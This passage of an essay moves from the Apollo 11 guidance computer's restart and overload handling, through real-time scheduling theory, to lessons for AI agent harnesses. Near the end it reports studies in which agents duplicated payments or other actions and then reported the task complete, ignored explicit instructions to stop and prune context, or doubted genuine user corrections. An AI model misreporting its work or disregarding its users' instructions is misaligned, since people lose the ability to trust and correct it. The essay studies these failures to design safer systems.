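Copps rounds this to about 4% of the program memory. About 40% of program testing included restarts. Anyone writing a protected program also had to understand parts of the machine that they could otherwise have ignored. Restart protection had never done anything in flight. In over 25 hours in space, the computer had not had one transient failure, and Copps thought the whole of Apollo might pass without one. He argued for keeping the feature because "only one successful recovery by restart might save a mission."

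A recovery that repeats the failed step can also loop forever. If the fault was still there, the computer might fail and restart so quickly that it never read the keyboard or the radio link. Switching it off might not help, because its memory kept its contents without power. The programmers therefore had the restart code first check whether somebody was holding down two particular keys together, because in a tight loop any later code might never run. If the keys were held down, the computer went to a fresh start instead of repeating the failed step.

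Apollo 11's repeated restarts were much less frequent than this. Guidance ran for many seconds between restarts, and the crew did not need the two keys, which would have ended the guidance program along with the loop.

### Checks in idle time and checks in hardware

The computer had two kinds of protection against its own faults, and they depended on the workload in opposite ways.

The self-test was software that wrote patterns into the changeable memory and read them back, and also checked that the fixed memory was readable. It ran inside a job that the programmers called DUMMYJOB, which had the lowest priority and got the processor only when there was nothing else to do. A computer as busy as Apollo 11's would have had no idle time for a self-test when its crew had the most reason to wonder whether it was working.

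In this case the loss may not have mattered much. To test a memory location, the program had to copy its contents elsewhere, write all zeros and then all ones, and put the original contents back. If a brief electrical fault occurred during the copying, the test could destroy good data without detecting anything. Copps thought the best time to run the test was before an important phase of the mission, not during one. Running it then also avoids the problem of idle time, since the test is over before the heavy work begins.

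The other protection was a set of six hardware detectors, any of which could force a restart. They did not need a core set or a place in the queue, so a backlog of jobs could not keep them from running. Parity Failure detected a word with a wrong check bit, and other circuits monitored the power supply and the timing oscillator. TC Trap detected an instruction that jumped to itself, and Rupt Lock detected interrupts that lasted too long or came too far apart.

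The sixth was the Night Watchman, a circuit that monitored a register called NEW JOB. The register showed whether a higher-priority job was waiting, and every job had to check it regularly. If no program checked it for too long, the circuit treated the software as stuck and restarted it. Engineers now call this kind of device a watchdog timer.

By the time the Night Watchman acted, a faulty program had probably been running out of control for a great many instructions, and Copps doubted that the memory would still be intact. Recovery was much more likely after a parity error in the fixed memory, because the circuit caught the error at once, before it could do other damage.

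None of the six measured how much work was waiting, either. On Apollo 11 the programs were following the rules but running late. The computer could not detect the overload until the Executive failed to find a free core set, and by then several unfinished copies of SERVICER had accumulated.

A hardware restart was also more abrupt than BAILOUT. It reset every output signal to a known state, including those that fired the thrusters and kept the engine on. The software then had to check whether the engine should be running and, if so, quickly restore its signal. Johnson and Giller use this example to explain why restart protection mattered, since failing to restore the signal could have shut down the engine during a burn.

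### Repairs after the flight

The simplest repair dealt with the cause. Eyles wrote the change request on July 23, 1969, three days after the landing. The new code checked whether the rendezvous radar's switch was in the LGC position. If it wasn't, the computer didn't need the antenna angles, so it sent a signal that held the radar's counters at zero and stopped the pulses. NASA also changed the checklist for later landings, and on Apollo 11 the crew set the switch to LGC before lifting off from the Moon.

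Cherry's team made two smaller changes that reduced the number of separate jobs. They moved MAKEPLAY's work into SERVICER, and they built the altitude comparison into Verb 57, the command astronauts used to accept the radar data. Aldrin had to request the comparison through a separate monitoring job, and he lost it. After the change, crews could see it without that job when they decided whether to accept the data.

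The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory also tried to make a similar surprise less likely. Cherry's plan included "what if" sessions between hardware and software staff, a board to review what the simulators left out, and a reading of the crew's checklist by people who knew the hardware. He thought the checklist reading alone could have prevented the alarms.

Allan Klumpp, who had designed the landing guidance equations, found a less obvious fault. If the drain on the processor was intermittent, or the workload fluctuated, an unfinished copy of SERVICER might not cause an alarm. It could be interrupted while sending commands to the autopilot, then wait in the queue until the computer had spare time. It would then resume where it had stopped and send the remaining commands, which might by then be wrong for the lander's situation.

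The full overload on Apollo 11 gave some protection against this, because each restart cleared the old fragments. A milder overload might never trigger a restart, and the fragments would then stay. Eyles describes the milder case as a possibility and does not say that it happened in flight.

Klumpp's solution, ready in time for Apollo 13, was to skip an occasional whole run of SERVICER when the computer fell behind. This load shedding took work from the most important job on board, but dropping whole cycles mattered more here than the job's importance. One missed cycle does little harm if the next begins two seconds later with new readings, whereas half a cycle that finishes late can send the lander a bad command.

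None of these repairs removed the requirement that SERVICER finish in two seconds. Adler and Eyles proposed a "variable SERVICER" whose cycle could run longer. The end of each run would request the next, so a second copy could never start while the first was unfinished. Every other job would run at a higher priority and finish within the cycle, and SERVICER would use the remaining time.

A rough calculation shows how little stretching Apollo 11 would have needed. With a display running, the computer had about 1.8 seconds of work in each two-second cycle. Suppose for simplicity that all of it occurs once per cycle, and that the radar takes 13.36% of the processor's time:

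1.8 ÷ (1 − 0.1336) ≈ 2.08 seconds

The true figure would have been slightly higher, because some of the work ran on a timer and would have run again during the extra time. Even so, guidance would have updated the lander's course a little less often, and there would have been no alarm or lost display.

Cherry pointed out two drawbacks of the design. Much of the code assumed a fixed two-second cycle, and engineers would find it harder to verify the lander's stability if the interval between readings and commands kept changing. The first problem was easier to solve than people had feared. The programmers measured the actual length of each cycle and used it in the few calculations that had assumed two seconds. By March 1970 Eyles had written up a working version, which withstood very high losses of processor time in tests.

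It never flew because NASA had decided that Apollo 17 would be the last landing, and with so few missions left, the board that controlled the software refused any major change to the landing programs. When Apollo 15 needed processor time for a terrain model, another programmer, Robert Covelli, freed it by having the computer take the landing radar's measurements at the same moment as the accelerometer readings.

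## What scheduling theory shows about overload

Cherry's team had set the landing program's margin of spare time by trial and error in simulations. Within four years of the landing, researchers could calculate a safe load for many control programs. In *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973), Liu and Layland determined how much work a single processor can handle if every task has to finish on time. Their paper came out of NASA-funded research at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

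On Apollo, a task was a very short piece of code that ran at a set time. In scheduling theory, a task is any recurring work, and each run of it is a job. Two numbers describe a task: its period (the time between requests) and its running time (the processor time each job takes). A job must finish before the next request for the same task. SERVICER would count as a task with a period of two seconds.

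### Shorter periods first

Under Liu and Layland's rule, a task's priority depends only on its period, and shorter periods get higher priority. Like the Executive, the scheduler always runs the waiting job with the highest priority. Engineers call this rate-monotonic scheduling. Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed set of priorities gets every job done on time, the rate-monotonic priorities do too.

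They also calculated how heavy the load can be before any deadline is at risk. A task's load is its running time divided by its period, so a task that needs 2 milliseconds every 10 has a load of 20%. With n tasks, every job finishes on time if the loads add up to no more than

n(2^(1/n) − 1)

This comes to 100% for one task, 83% for two and 78% for three, and it approaches 69% as the number of tasks grows.

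An example with two tasks shows why the other 17% can't always be used. Suppose one task takes 41 milliseconds every 100 and the other takes 59 every 141, for a total load of about 83%. When both make a request at the same moment, the short-period task runs for the first 41 milliseconds and the long-period task runs from then until 100. The short-period task then starts again and runs until 141, which is the long-period task's deadline. If either task needed slightly more time, the long-period task would be late, even though the processor is idle at other times.

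A heavier load may still fit. For example, two tasks can use all of the processor's time if the longer period is an exact multiple of the shorter one. An engineer can settle any case by checking the worst moment, when every task makes a request at once. If all the jobs requested then finish on time, all later ones will too.

The calculation assumes regular requests, constant running times and tasks that don't wait for each other. Liu and Layland called the first two assumptions perhaps the "most important and least defensible." An engineer can instead use each task's longest running time and shortest gap between requests, but this may leave much of the processor unused. The radar fault on Apollo 11 broke the assumption of constant running times by slowing every job at once.

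### A display and a safety check

A task's period reflects how often it runs, which may have little to do with its importance. Suppose a display needs 2 units of processor time every 4 units, and a safety check needs 4 units every 10. The load is 50% + 40% = 90%. This is above the 83% limit, so the formula doesn't guarantee that both tasks will meet their deadlines, but they do. The display has the shorter period, so it runs first. The check runs in the gaps and finishes at time 8, before its deadline at 10.

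Now the display needs 3 units, which raises the load to 115%. The display still finishes on time, because nothing can interrupt it. The check gets one unit in each gap, so by time 10 it has had only 2 of its 4 units. If the scheduler drops that job and starts the next, the new job gets 3 units. The pattern then repeats, so the check never finishes.

The display caused the overload, but the check was the task that failed. In a rate-monotonic system, the task with the longest period gets only the time the other tasks leave, so it is normally the first to run out of time, regardless of its importance. SERVICER was vulnerable in the same way because it was at the bottom of the lunar module's priority list.

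An engineer can raise the check's priority by splitting it into slices of 1 unit every 2.5 units. The check's load is still 40%, but its period is now shorter than the display's, so the same rule ranks it above the display. Giving the unsplit check top priority would make it run from 0 to 4, and the display would miss its first deadline even if the display needed only its usual 2 units.

```
D = display, C = check. Each letter is half a unit, from time 0 to 10.

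Display needs 2               DDDDCCCCDDDDCCCCDDDD
Display needs 3               DDDDDDCCDDDDDDCCDDDD
Display needs 3, check split  CCDDDCCDDDCCDDDCCDDD
```

The split check gets all 4 units it needs by time 8.5, but the display now misses four out of five deadlines. If the check needs only 2 units again, both tasks finish on time.

This method is called period transformation. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007), Vestal credits it to a 1986 paper by Lui Sha, John Lehoczky and Ragunathan Rajkumar, and writes that its original purpose was graceful degradation in overload.

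*Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022), a review of the field, describes the drawbacks of splitting the check into slices. The processor must switch between tasks more often. Either a programmer must find suitable places to cut the code, or a timer must pause it wherever it happens to be. If the pause comes while the check has locked some shared data, other tasks can't use that data until a later slice releases it.

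### Nearest deadline first

Liu and Layland also analyzed earliest-deadline scheduling, which always runs the waiting job with the nearest deadline, so priorities change as the system runs. Under this rule, every job finishes on time as long as the total load is no more than 100%, which avoids the 17% loss in the example with two awkward periods.

In overload, it is harder to tell what will fail. Suppose the computer runs the display that needs 3 units and the check in one piece, and late jobs keep running until they finish. At time 8, the check is due at 10 and the display at 12, so the check runs first and finishes just in time, and the display finishes at 13, one unit late. Together, the two tasks need 23 units of work in every 20 units of time, so the backlog keeps growing, and every job due after time 20 is late.

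Lateness spreads because a late job has the earliest deadline, so it runs before jobs that could still have finished on time and makes some of them late too. The scheduler could limit the backlog by abandoning any job that is unfinished at its deadline, but the time already spent on that job would be wasted.

### How little a scheduler can guarantee

In *On-line Scheduling in the Presence of Overload*, Baruah, Koren and colleagues looked for the best performance that any scheduling rule, however sophisticated, could achieve. Their motivating example was an overheating nuclear plant whose control computer suddenly has more corrections to make than it can finish.

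In the model, jobs arrive at a single processor at unpredictable times. The scheduler has no information about a job until it arrives, and then receives its exact running time, deadline and value. It can switch between jobs without penalty. A job counts for its full value if it finishes by its deadline and for nothing otherwise, even if it was nearly done. In the basic version, a job's value equals its running time.

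Baruah and colleagues compared schedulers without foresight with a clairvoyant one that has the whole list of jobs in advance. They proved that no scheduler without foresight can guarantee more than a quarter of the value that the clairvoyant one would obtain.

In the proof, an opponent invents jobs in response to the scheduler's choices. The opponent offers a job of length 1 that must start at once to meet its deadline. During the same period, the opponent sends tiny jobs one after another, worth about 1 in total. If the scheduler leaves the long job for a tiny one, the opponent stops sending them, and the scheduler has gained almost no value.

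If the scheduler stays with the long job, the opponent waits until that job is nearly finished and then offers one of length 3, which also has to start at once. If the scheduler finishes the original job, it earns 1, but with foresight it could have done the tiny jobs and then the job of length 3, for a total of 4. If it switches, it loses the original job and soon has to choose again between finishing the job of length 3 and starting one of length 8. If it finishes the job of length 3, it earns 3, but the clairvoyant scheduler earns 1 + 3 + 8 = 12.

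The opponent can make the lengths slightly smaller than this, so that they eventually stop growing. Even a scheduler that always switches then gets no more than about a quarter.

*On the competitiveness of on-line real-time task scheduling* (Baruah, Koren and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheduler that guarantees a quarter, so the limit is exact. It also proves that no scheduler can guarantee more than half with two processors.

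Earliest-deadline scheduling guarantees all of the available value at a load of 100%. Just above 100%, no scheduler can guarantee more than 38.5% of that value, and the limit falls to 25% as the load reaches 200%.

It is lower still when some jobs are worth more than others for the same amount of running time. If the most valuable work is worth k times as much per unit of time as the least valuable, the limit is

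1 / (1 + √k)²

This is about 17% for k = 2, about 6% for k = 10, and below 1% for k = 100. (The 1991 paper prints .028 for k = 10, but its formula gives .058.)

These are worst cases, and schedulers usually do better on ordinary workloads. The limit of a quarter also assumes that deadlines can be arbitrarily tight. Baruah and Haritsa's *Scheduling for overload in real-time systems* presents a scheduler that does better when every job has some time to spare.

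Even so, a method that usually works can fail badly on particular patterns. The computer scientist C. Douglass Locke designed a widely used scheduler that dropped some of the less important jobs at random during overload. In most simulations, it did about as well as a scheduler that Baruah and colleagues had designed to guarantee a fifth of the value. But when they simulated bursts of ten short jobs of 5 units each, together with one long job of 100 units, Locke's scheduler obtained 3.3% of the available value and theirs obtained 68.7%.

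The limit applies to the total value of all jobs, so it doesn't rule out protecting one particular job. The split safety check finished on time at a load of 115% because an engineer knew in advance how much time it needed and how often it had to run.

### Keeping criticality apart from priority

Splitting the check worked because somebody had decided it mattered more than the display. Aircraft engineers make such decisions formally. Vestal, who worked at Honeywell, uses a standard in which a safety analysis gives each piece of software a level from A, where an error might cause the loss of the aircraft, to D, where an error might at worst be inconvenient. Vestal treats this level as the task's criticality and keeps it separate from the task's priority.

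Vestal's method starts from the fact that a program's longest possible running time is hard to determine. For a minor function, engineers might use the longest time seen in normal tests. For a more critical one, they might design tests to provoke the worst case, and for the most critical, they might trace every path through the code and count processor cycles. More careful methods tend to produce larger estimates. In one set of avionics software, engineers had budgeted running times that added up to 93% of the processor's time, but the longest times they had measured added up to 80.4%.

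Vestal gives each task several estimates, one for each level. To check whether a task will meet its deadline, an engineer uses the estimates for that task's level, both for the task itself and for everything that can interrupt it. An engineer checking a level D task therefore doesn't have to use the most pessimistic estimate for every other task.

An example from the paper shows how this affects priorities. A level B task runs every 2 units and takes 1 unit by its level B estimate, but 2 by the stricter level A estimate. A level A task runs every 4 units and takes 1. Under the shorter-period-first rule, the level B task goes first. By the level A estimates it could use the entire processor, so the level A task is not guaranteed to run. If the level A task goes first, both tasks pass.

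But a scheduler can't simply assign priorities by criticality instead of by period. Burns and Davis describe a critical job with a long running time and a minor one with a very early deadline. Suppose the critical job needs 99 units by time 100 and the minor job needs 1 unit by time 2. Both finish on time if the minor job runs first, but if the critical job runs first, the minor job is late unless the processor is 50 times faster.

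So a minor task may have to interrupt a critical one. Heiser (2026) concludes in *MCS safety* that the operating system must then isolate the tasks, so that the minor task can't take more time than it should.

Vestal tested the method on three sets of avionics software. For one set, traditional analysis showed that every running time could grow by 7% before a deadline was at risk. Vestal's analysis combined with period transformation raised that to 70%. The company had not collected separate estimates for each level, so Vestal constructed them from the budgets and measurements, and called the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

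### Should less critical tasks be dropped?

Burns and Davis credit Sanjoy Baruah with the rule for dropping tasks, which Vestal's paper does not include. In the rule's simplest form, a system has two levels of criticality and starts in a normal mode, in which every task runs. Each task has an ordinary estimate of its running time, and critical tasks also have a more cautious one. If a critical task uses up its ordinary estimate without finishing, the system switches mode, drops all the less critical tasks, and lets the critical ones run for up to their cautious estimates.

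Suppose, in the example of the display and the unsplit check, that the check's ordinary estimate is 4 units and its cautious estimate is 6. At time 8 the check has used 4 units and is not finished. Without a switch, the display would run from 8 to 10, and the check would miss its deadline. The switch makes the system drop the display, so the check gets the last 2 units it needs.

An overrun by a less critical task is easier to handle. The system can stop the display when it reaches its 2-unit limit, so the check loses no time.

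Burns and Davis report simulations with 20 tasks, about half of them critical, in which each cautious estimate was twice the ordinary one. Setting priorities purely by criticality met the deadlines of the fewest task sets. Vestal's method did better, and the methods that dropped less-critical tasks did best.

Many engineers who build mixed-criticality systems don't want to drop the less critical tasks, which are there for a reason. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, write that it "strains credulity" to suppose that some tasks need never run again after a brief overload. Developers had told them in confidence about highly critical functions that depend on input from less critical ones. These functions can manage without that input for a while, on the assumption that the task supplying it will restart. Graydon and Bate therefore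 want every scheme that drops tasks to specify when they come back.

One reply is that the switch is mainly a way to prove that a system is safe. Burns and Davis argue that a well-built aircraft system should stay in normal mode throughout its life. Engineers have to prove that the critical tasks would survive a switch, but they don't expect one to happen. This reply is reasonable for aircraft systems, but Burns and Davis accept that switches may occur in less critical applications, such as some in cars.

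For those cases, researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the less critical work without abandoning all of it. The system can finish jobs it has already started, run less critical tasks less often or at a lower priority, or give each of them less time. It can also move some of them to another processor. If it still has to drop tasks, it can drop them one group at a time, in an order the designers have set.

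A system can also return to normal in several ways. The simplest is to wait until the processor is idle. Another is to track how much extra time a critical job has used, subtract the time other jobs free up by finishing early or not running, and return to normal when none of the extra time is left. In simulations, this second method restored the full set of tasks much sooner than waiting for the processor to go idle.

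A more basic objection is that the official levels don't reliably show how much harm dropping a task would do. Under the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, the level depends on how likely a failure is as well as how bad it would be. A function whose failure would be disastrous but very unlikely may therefore get a low level, and dropping it on purpose makes that failure certain.

The same standard allows engineers to build a highly critical function from several less critical parts that work in different ways, so that one can take over if another fails. Dropping one removes the protection that justified the design. Burns and Davis conclude, "Functionality that has low criticality cannot simply be dropped."

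Gentler ways of shedding load don't fully solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide which tasks to cut back. Graydon and Bate suggest a separate rating, called "importance," for the harm a missed deadline would cause. Some schemes that drop tasks in a set order use such a rating.

Research on these questions has continued, and the fourteenth and final edition of Burns and Davis's review, *Mixed Criticality Systems* (2026), covers work through the end of 2025.

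### What engineers must know in advance

| Result | What engineers must know before the system runs |
|---|---|
| Rate-monotonic load limit | Every task's period and longest running time, and that no task has to wait for another |
| Period transformation | The same, plus which tasks to protect and how to pause them safely |
| Earliest-deadline guarantee | Every task's period and longest running time, to show that the load is no more than 100% |
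| Limit of one quarter | Nothing about individual jobs, but each job must arrive with an exact running time, deadline and value |
| Mixed-criticality scheduling | Every task's period, deadline and criticality, with at least two running-time estimates for critical tasks |
| Reduced service for less critical tasks | The same, plus how far each task can be cut back, or the order in which to drop tasks |

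Of these results, only the limit of one quarter covers unplanned jobs. A scheduler that also had to guess each job's running time could not guarantee more than that, since it would have less information.

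## Where an AI agent differs from a flight computer

Cherry's team knew roughly how long each landing job took, which jobs the landing needed and what a restart would leave intact. The developer of an AI agent may know none of this when the agent starts work, because the user hasn't yet chosen the task.

### The case for copying Apollo

There is still a good case for copying Apollo. The flight computer and an AI agent both have fixed capacity, mix optional work with essential work, and meet loads that nobody planned for. A radar fault caused the overload on the lunar module, and an agent might meet a log file a thousand times longer than expected. Both also have to recover without outside help. An agent that works overnight, for example, has nobody to fix its context.

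The essential part of a context may also be small. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured what a coding agent had in its context after fixing a typical software bug. Of 48,400 tokens, tool results took up 30,400 and the model's own text and tool calls 13,700. The initial instructions took up 4,400, or about 9%, and standing rules were at most part of those. A harness could protect all of the instructions and still be able to cut from the other 90% or so of the context.

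Lu (2026), in *From Space to the Subsurface*, makes a similar case for oil and gas drilling. A tool at the bottom of a well can send only about ten bits a second to the surface, so it has to operate on its own. Lu takes three rules from Apollo: schedule by priority, define which work may be abandoned, and resume from a recorded point. In a small simulation, a burst of sensor data pushes demand to 1.77 times the computer's capacity. A scheduler that takes jobs in order of arrival misses the safety task's deadline in 13 of 120 cycles, while one that runs the safety task first and discards expendable work never misses it.

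Lu's simulation supports load shedding, but it differs from Apollo's computer. It gives the safety task the highest priority, whereas the lunar module's computer gave guidance the lowest and relied on a restart that cleared everything. Lu describes that restart correctly but wrongly says the computer had no watchdog timer; the Night Watchman was one. The simulation also labels expendable work in advance, but an agent's work usually arrives without such labels.

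| | Lunar module's computer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Engineers timed jobs in simulation | Varies widely, even between runs of one task |
| Replacement | A new SERVICER run makes the old one obsolete | New tool output can replace old output, but a new message rarely cancels an old rule |
| Recovery | Position stays in memory, and new measurements arrive | A rule may exist only in the text being cleared, and some actions are irreversible |
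| Authority | Programmers fixed and tested the restart list before flight | Tasks and rules arrive during use |
| Stopping | Impossible in powered descent | Often possible |

### How long a model will take

A language model writes one token at a time, picks each partly at random, and stops when it picks a token that marks the end. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) concludes that answer length is inherently uncertain, and gives the scheduler a range of likely lengths instead of one estimate. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts 20 times each on two fairly small models. In ordinary conversation, the standard deviation of answer length was 10% to 47% of the average.

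An AI agent's resource use varies more than a flight computer's, because each answer affects what the agent does next. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 coding problems and ran each problem four times. On the same problem, the run with the highest token use averaged about twice as many tokens as the run with the lowest, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. The models' advance estimates of their own token use were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Experts' time estimates weren't a reliable guide to token use either. About 7% of the tasks they had put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they had put at over an hour.

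The time each token takes depends on how busy the server is. In *Presage*, Zhu, Fan and Zhu (2026) tested an agent that tries several solutions in parallel and merges them. The agent averaged 20 seconds under a light load and 83 seconds when requests arrived three times as often.

Forecasts of token use improve once a run is under way. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a predictor on recorded runs. For one model on coding tasks, the predictor's average error was 144,000 tokens before the start and 80,000 when it updated after each call, partly because less of the run was left to predict. In a separate test on repeated tasks, the opening forecast included a range meant to contain the true total 90% of the time. The range averaged 752,500 tokens wide but contained the total only 82% of the time.

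Measuring the particular task helps, as it did for Cherry's team. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that after one eleven-cent trial run of a new task, predictions of its token use under other instructions and settings had a typical error of 36%. Without a trial run, the error was 161%. But Apollo's landing program had a margin of only about 10%, so an agent with a 36% error would need far more spare capacity. A trial run also doesn't help when the agent's next task is unknown.

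### What happens when a model has to stop early

A developer who can't predict how long a model will run can limit its running time. The limit provides the maximum that scheduling theory requires, but it may make the answer worse.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off models partway through their reasoning on math and programming problems. Earlier cutoffs generally led to lower accuracy. They also didn't always save time, because on hard problems models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. Some wrote their reasoning in code comments. When the researchers asked the models to hurry instead, accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%, largely because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately.

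The main tests used only models that anyone can download, because companies that sell access to closed models don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning. None of the tests involved a safety review, but a reviewing model might fail in the same way. A harness can detect a missing verdict and block the action, but it would have trouble telling a rushed verdict from a careful one.

Short, uniform answers are easier to plan for. *BeLLMan* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the length of answers to the load on the service. For summaries of research papers, its length predictions were off by 36 words on average. A yes-or-no verdict should be even more predictable, unless the reviewer reasons at length first.

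### Schedulers for agents' model calls

Researchers have also built schedulers that decide which agent's call to the model runs next, mostly to increase speed. Presage, built by Zhu and colleagues, predicts how much work each agent has left and favors those with the least, which reduces the average wait. This depends on good predictions. In a test of three earlier schedulers, even the best took nearly twice as long on average as an ideal one given every running time in advance. *Astraea* (2025) also uses an agent's history and predicted behavior to shorten completion times.

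These schedulers have to keep revising their plans, because an agent's later calls don't exist until the earlier ones return. *HexAGenT* (2026) describes a scheduler that replans in the background as new calls appear, and discards a plan that arrives after its call has started. *Heddle* (2026) describes one for agents in training that reorders the waiting calls as its predictions improve.

While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results in the graphics processor's memory, and these grow with the answer. An interrupted call either keeps that memory, as a suspended Apollo job kept its core set, or gives it up and has to redo the work later. Li, Chen and their coauthors designed a scheduler that accounts for this memory use and repeated work and doesn't need length predictions. It starts from the order of arrival and moves some requests forward by a limited amount. In their tests,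 it cut completion times for the slowest 1% of requests by up to 35 to 50% compared with a shortest-first scheduler, which had perfect predictions but kept pushing long requests back.

Expected length and urgency, like Apollo's priority numbers, don't measure how critical a job is, so scheduling by them can delay a safety check. Shortest-first scheduling would run a quick yes-or-no review early, but it would delay a review that needs long reasoning, which is probably the difficult case. *Agent.xpu* (2025) uses one queue for requests that need an immediate response and another for background work. A safety review of an unattended agent might end up in the background queue because no person is waiting for it.

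### Old readings and old rules

After an overload, the lunar module's computer could discard old copies of SERVICER because a newer copy had newer readings. Much of an agent's context is similarly replaceable. Xiao and colleagues read the records of 100 runs by a coding agent and found waste in almost all of them, such as long lists of passed tests, repeated code, and files the agent had opened while looking for a different one. When a cheaper model removed this material during later runs, the agent performed as well as before with 40 to 60% less input.

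In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted material at random while testing two coding agents on 100 tasks. They used 42 deletion settings and made 9,400 runs, including repeated runs with nothing deleted. When the two most recent steps always stayed intact, the number of tasks solved did not drop significantly in 37 of 42 results. Even deleting all the older reasoning made no significant difference.

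Old tool output was harder to do without. One agent that lost all of it still solved 70 tasks, compared with about 75 normally, but its typical run was 73% longer. The agents were fetching deleted material again, going back to deleted file contents 1.5 to 5 times as often as to contents they still had.

An agent can read a file again, much as a flight computer can take a new radar measurement, because the source is still there. But a rule that a user typed once may have no other source. The experiment left the task instructions in place, so it doesn't show that an agent can do without them.

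It also mattered whether the agent could see that something was missing. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues sometimes replaced a whole tool result with a note about the deletion, and sometimes removed only scattered tokens. When they removed tokens, one agent sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. A summary that omits a rule leaves neither a note nor fragments, so the agent has no reason to look for the rule.

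Keeping only the newest item is therefore the wrong policy for instructions. Suppose a user writes "ask before deleting anything," and an hour later writes "clean up the test folder." The first message still applies, because it was meant for requests like the second. "You can delete the test folder without asking" would change the rule, but only for that folder. Apollo's phase tables kept only the latest entry for each group of work. An agent's list of rules would need to keep the old entries too, and someone or something would have to judge whether a new message adds a rule, changes one or does neither.

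### What survives, and what happens twice

According to Copps, an Apollo restart could work even if the processor's few fast registers lost their contents, but the program memory and the changeable memory had to be intact. The lander's position and speed were in changeable memory, so guidance could pick them up and correct them with new measurements. If that memory was damaged, the crew needed help from the ground to reload it.

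Compaction clears the equivalent of the changeable memory, so a rule that exists only in the conversation may be lost.

Recovery can also repeat actions. An astronaut who pressed a key just as the computer restarted might have to press it again, which did no harm, but an agent that resends a payment may charge a customer twice.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. In some tests, the service carried out a request but its reply never arrived. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models nearly always checked whether the request had gone through before trying again, and repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. But when the first request was delayed and still on its way, the check found nothing. The same models then sent a second request in 56% of cases, and both requests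 took effect.

More careful checking can't fully solve this. A lost request and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one arrives. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend a lost request, so it will sometimes resend a delayed one too. It could wait first, but it can't know how long to wait unless the delay has a known limit. In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user reading the report would probably not have noticed the duplicate.

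To avoid repeating an action, the agent attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request, and the service carries out only one request per key. The keys resemble the waypoints that made Apollo's additions safe to repeat. When Li made every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Apollo's programmers could make their own code safe to repeat, but an agent depends on the companies whose services it uses to accept keys.

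Li's tests used artificial failures. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied natural ones, in which an agent's own code crashed after changing something in a simulated app. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries left harm behind, with a plausible range of 16 to 34%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an earlier action, and the rest deleted data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, and many involved older models, so the rate may be quite different with other apps or newer models.

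Keys can fail when the model has to supply them. In a trial with 17 cases, a small model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code, and its keys didn't detectably reduce the harm. It would be safer for the harness to create and store the keys.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a version of this. It lists a shortened context among the reasons an agent may repeat a call, since the agent may no longer have a record of the first one. Its software computes the key from the content of the request and, by default, blocks repeats for 24 hours. That would catch many duplicates, but two identical requests can both be legitimate. Trofimov and Novikov found that keys of this kind would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

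### Who sets the rules

Apollo's restart tables were part of the hardware. Copps explains that a word in the fixed memory depended on whether a wire ran through a magnetic core or around it. The laboratory could test the tables before launch, but nothing could alter them in flight, so Aldrin could not protect the altitude display when it turned out to matter. An agent's user can add a rule at any time and put it in a file that the harness reloads. This is an advantage over Apollo, but nobody can test every combination of rules in advance.

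The Executive also applied priorities mechanically. A model's tendency to put one instruction above another comes from training, so it's less dependable. Xiao and colleagues first tried to have the agent prune its own context with a tool for deleting old steps. They told it, partly in capitals, to use only that tool and stop working on the original task, but the 2025 models they tried often carried on anyway. They then moved the pruning to a separate module that the harness runs without the agent's involvement.

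Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when users sent corrections while a model was reasoning. Models often questioned whether the corrections were genuine, even though their opening instructions had told them to expect corrections. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Adding a short statement in the model's own voice, confirming that the user had sent the correction, solved the problem on the easier math sets but not on harder ones. So the wording affected how much weight an instruction received, whereas an Apollo job's priority was just a number.

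Newer models may be much better at this. But a developer doesn't have to rely on the model for everything, because the harness can enforce an order as strictly as the Executive did.

### When an agent can stop

A lander in powered descent can't wait while somebody investigates an alarm, because its engine is burning fuel and without the engine it falls. The crew could have aborted, but that would have been another demanding maneuver. Copps thought that after a restart it might be best to switch to backup equipment until the crew could trust the computer again.

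Many agents can just stop. If a coding agent's safety check is unavailable, the agent can wait an hour and the code will still be there. The harness can stop the agent by not running its next tool call, without having to interrupt the model's reasoning.

Pausing is safe when the situation won't get worse in the meantime and the agent hasn't left anything half done. An agent that has taken an old server out of service but not yet started the new one should finish or undo the change before it stops. Pausing also doesn't cancel requests the agent has already sent. In Li's tests, a delayed request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, whatever the agent did during that time.

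Some agents cannot safely stop at an arbitrary moment. A car that freezes in the fast lane is dangerous, and a trading agent that stops may leave its owner with a losing investment. In drilling, fluid under pressure can force its way into a well, and Lu writes that the control system must keep protecting the well and avoid "a hard stop that loses the well." These systems need a fallback that takes some action, such as pulling over or closing a position.

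### Where the comparison fits

Apollo is a close match for an agent that repeats a known routine, such as checking a company's backups every night, under rules its developer wrote in advance. The developer can time the routine, list the steps that must keep running and interrupt it to see what happens, much as the MIT engineers did.

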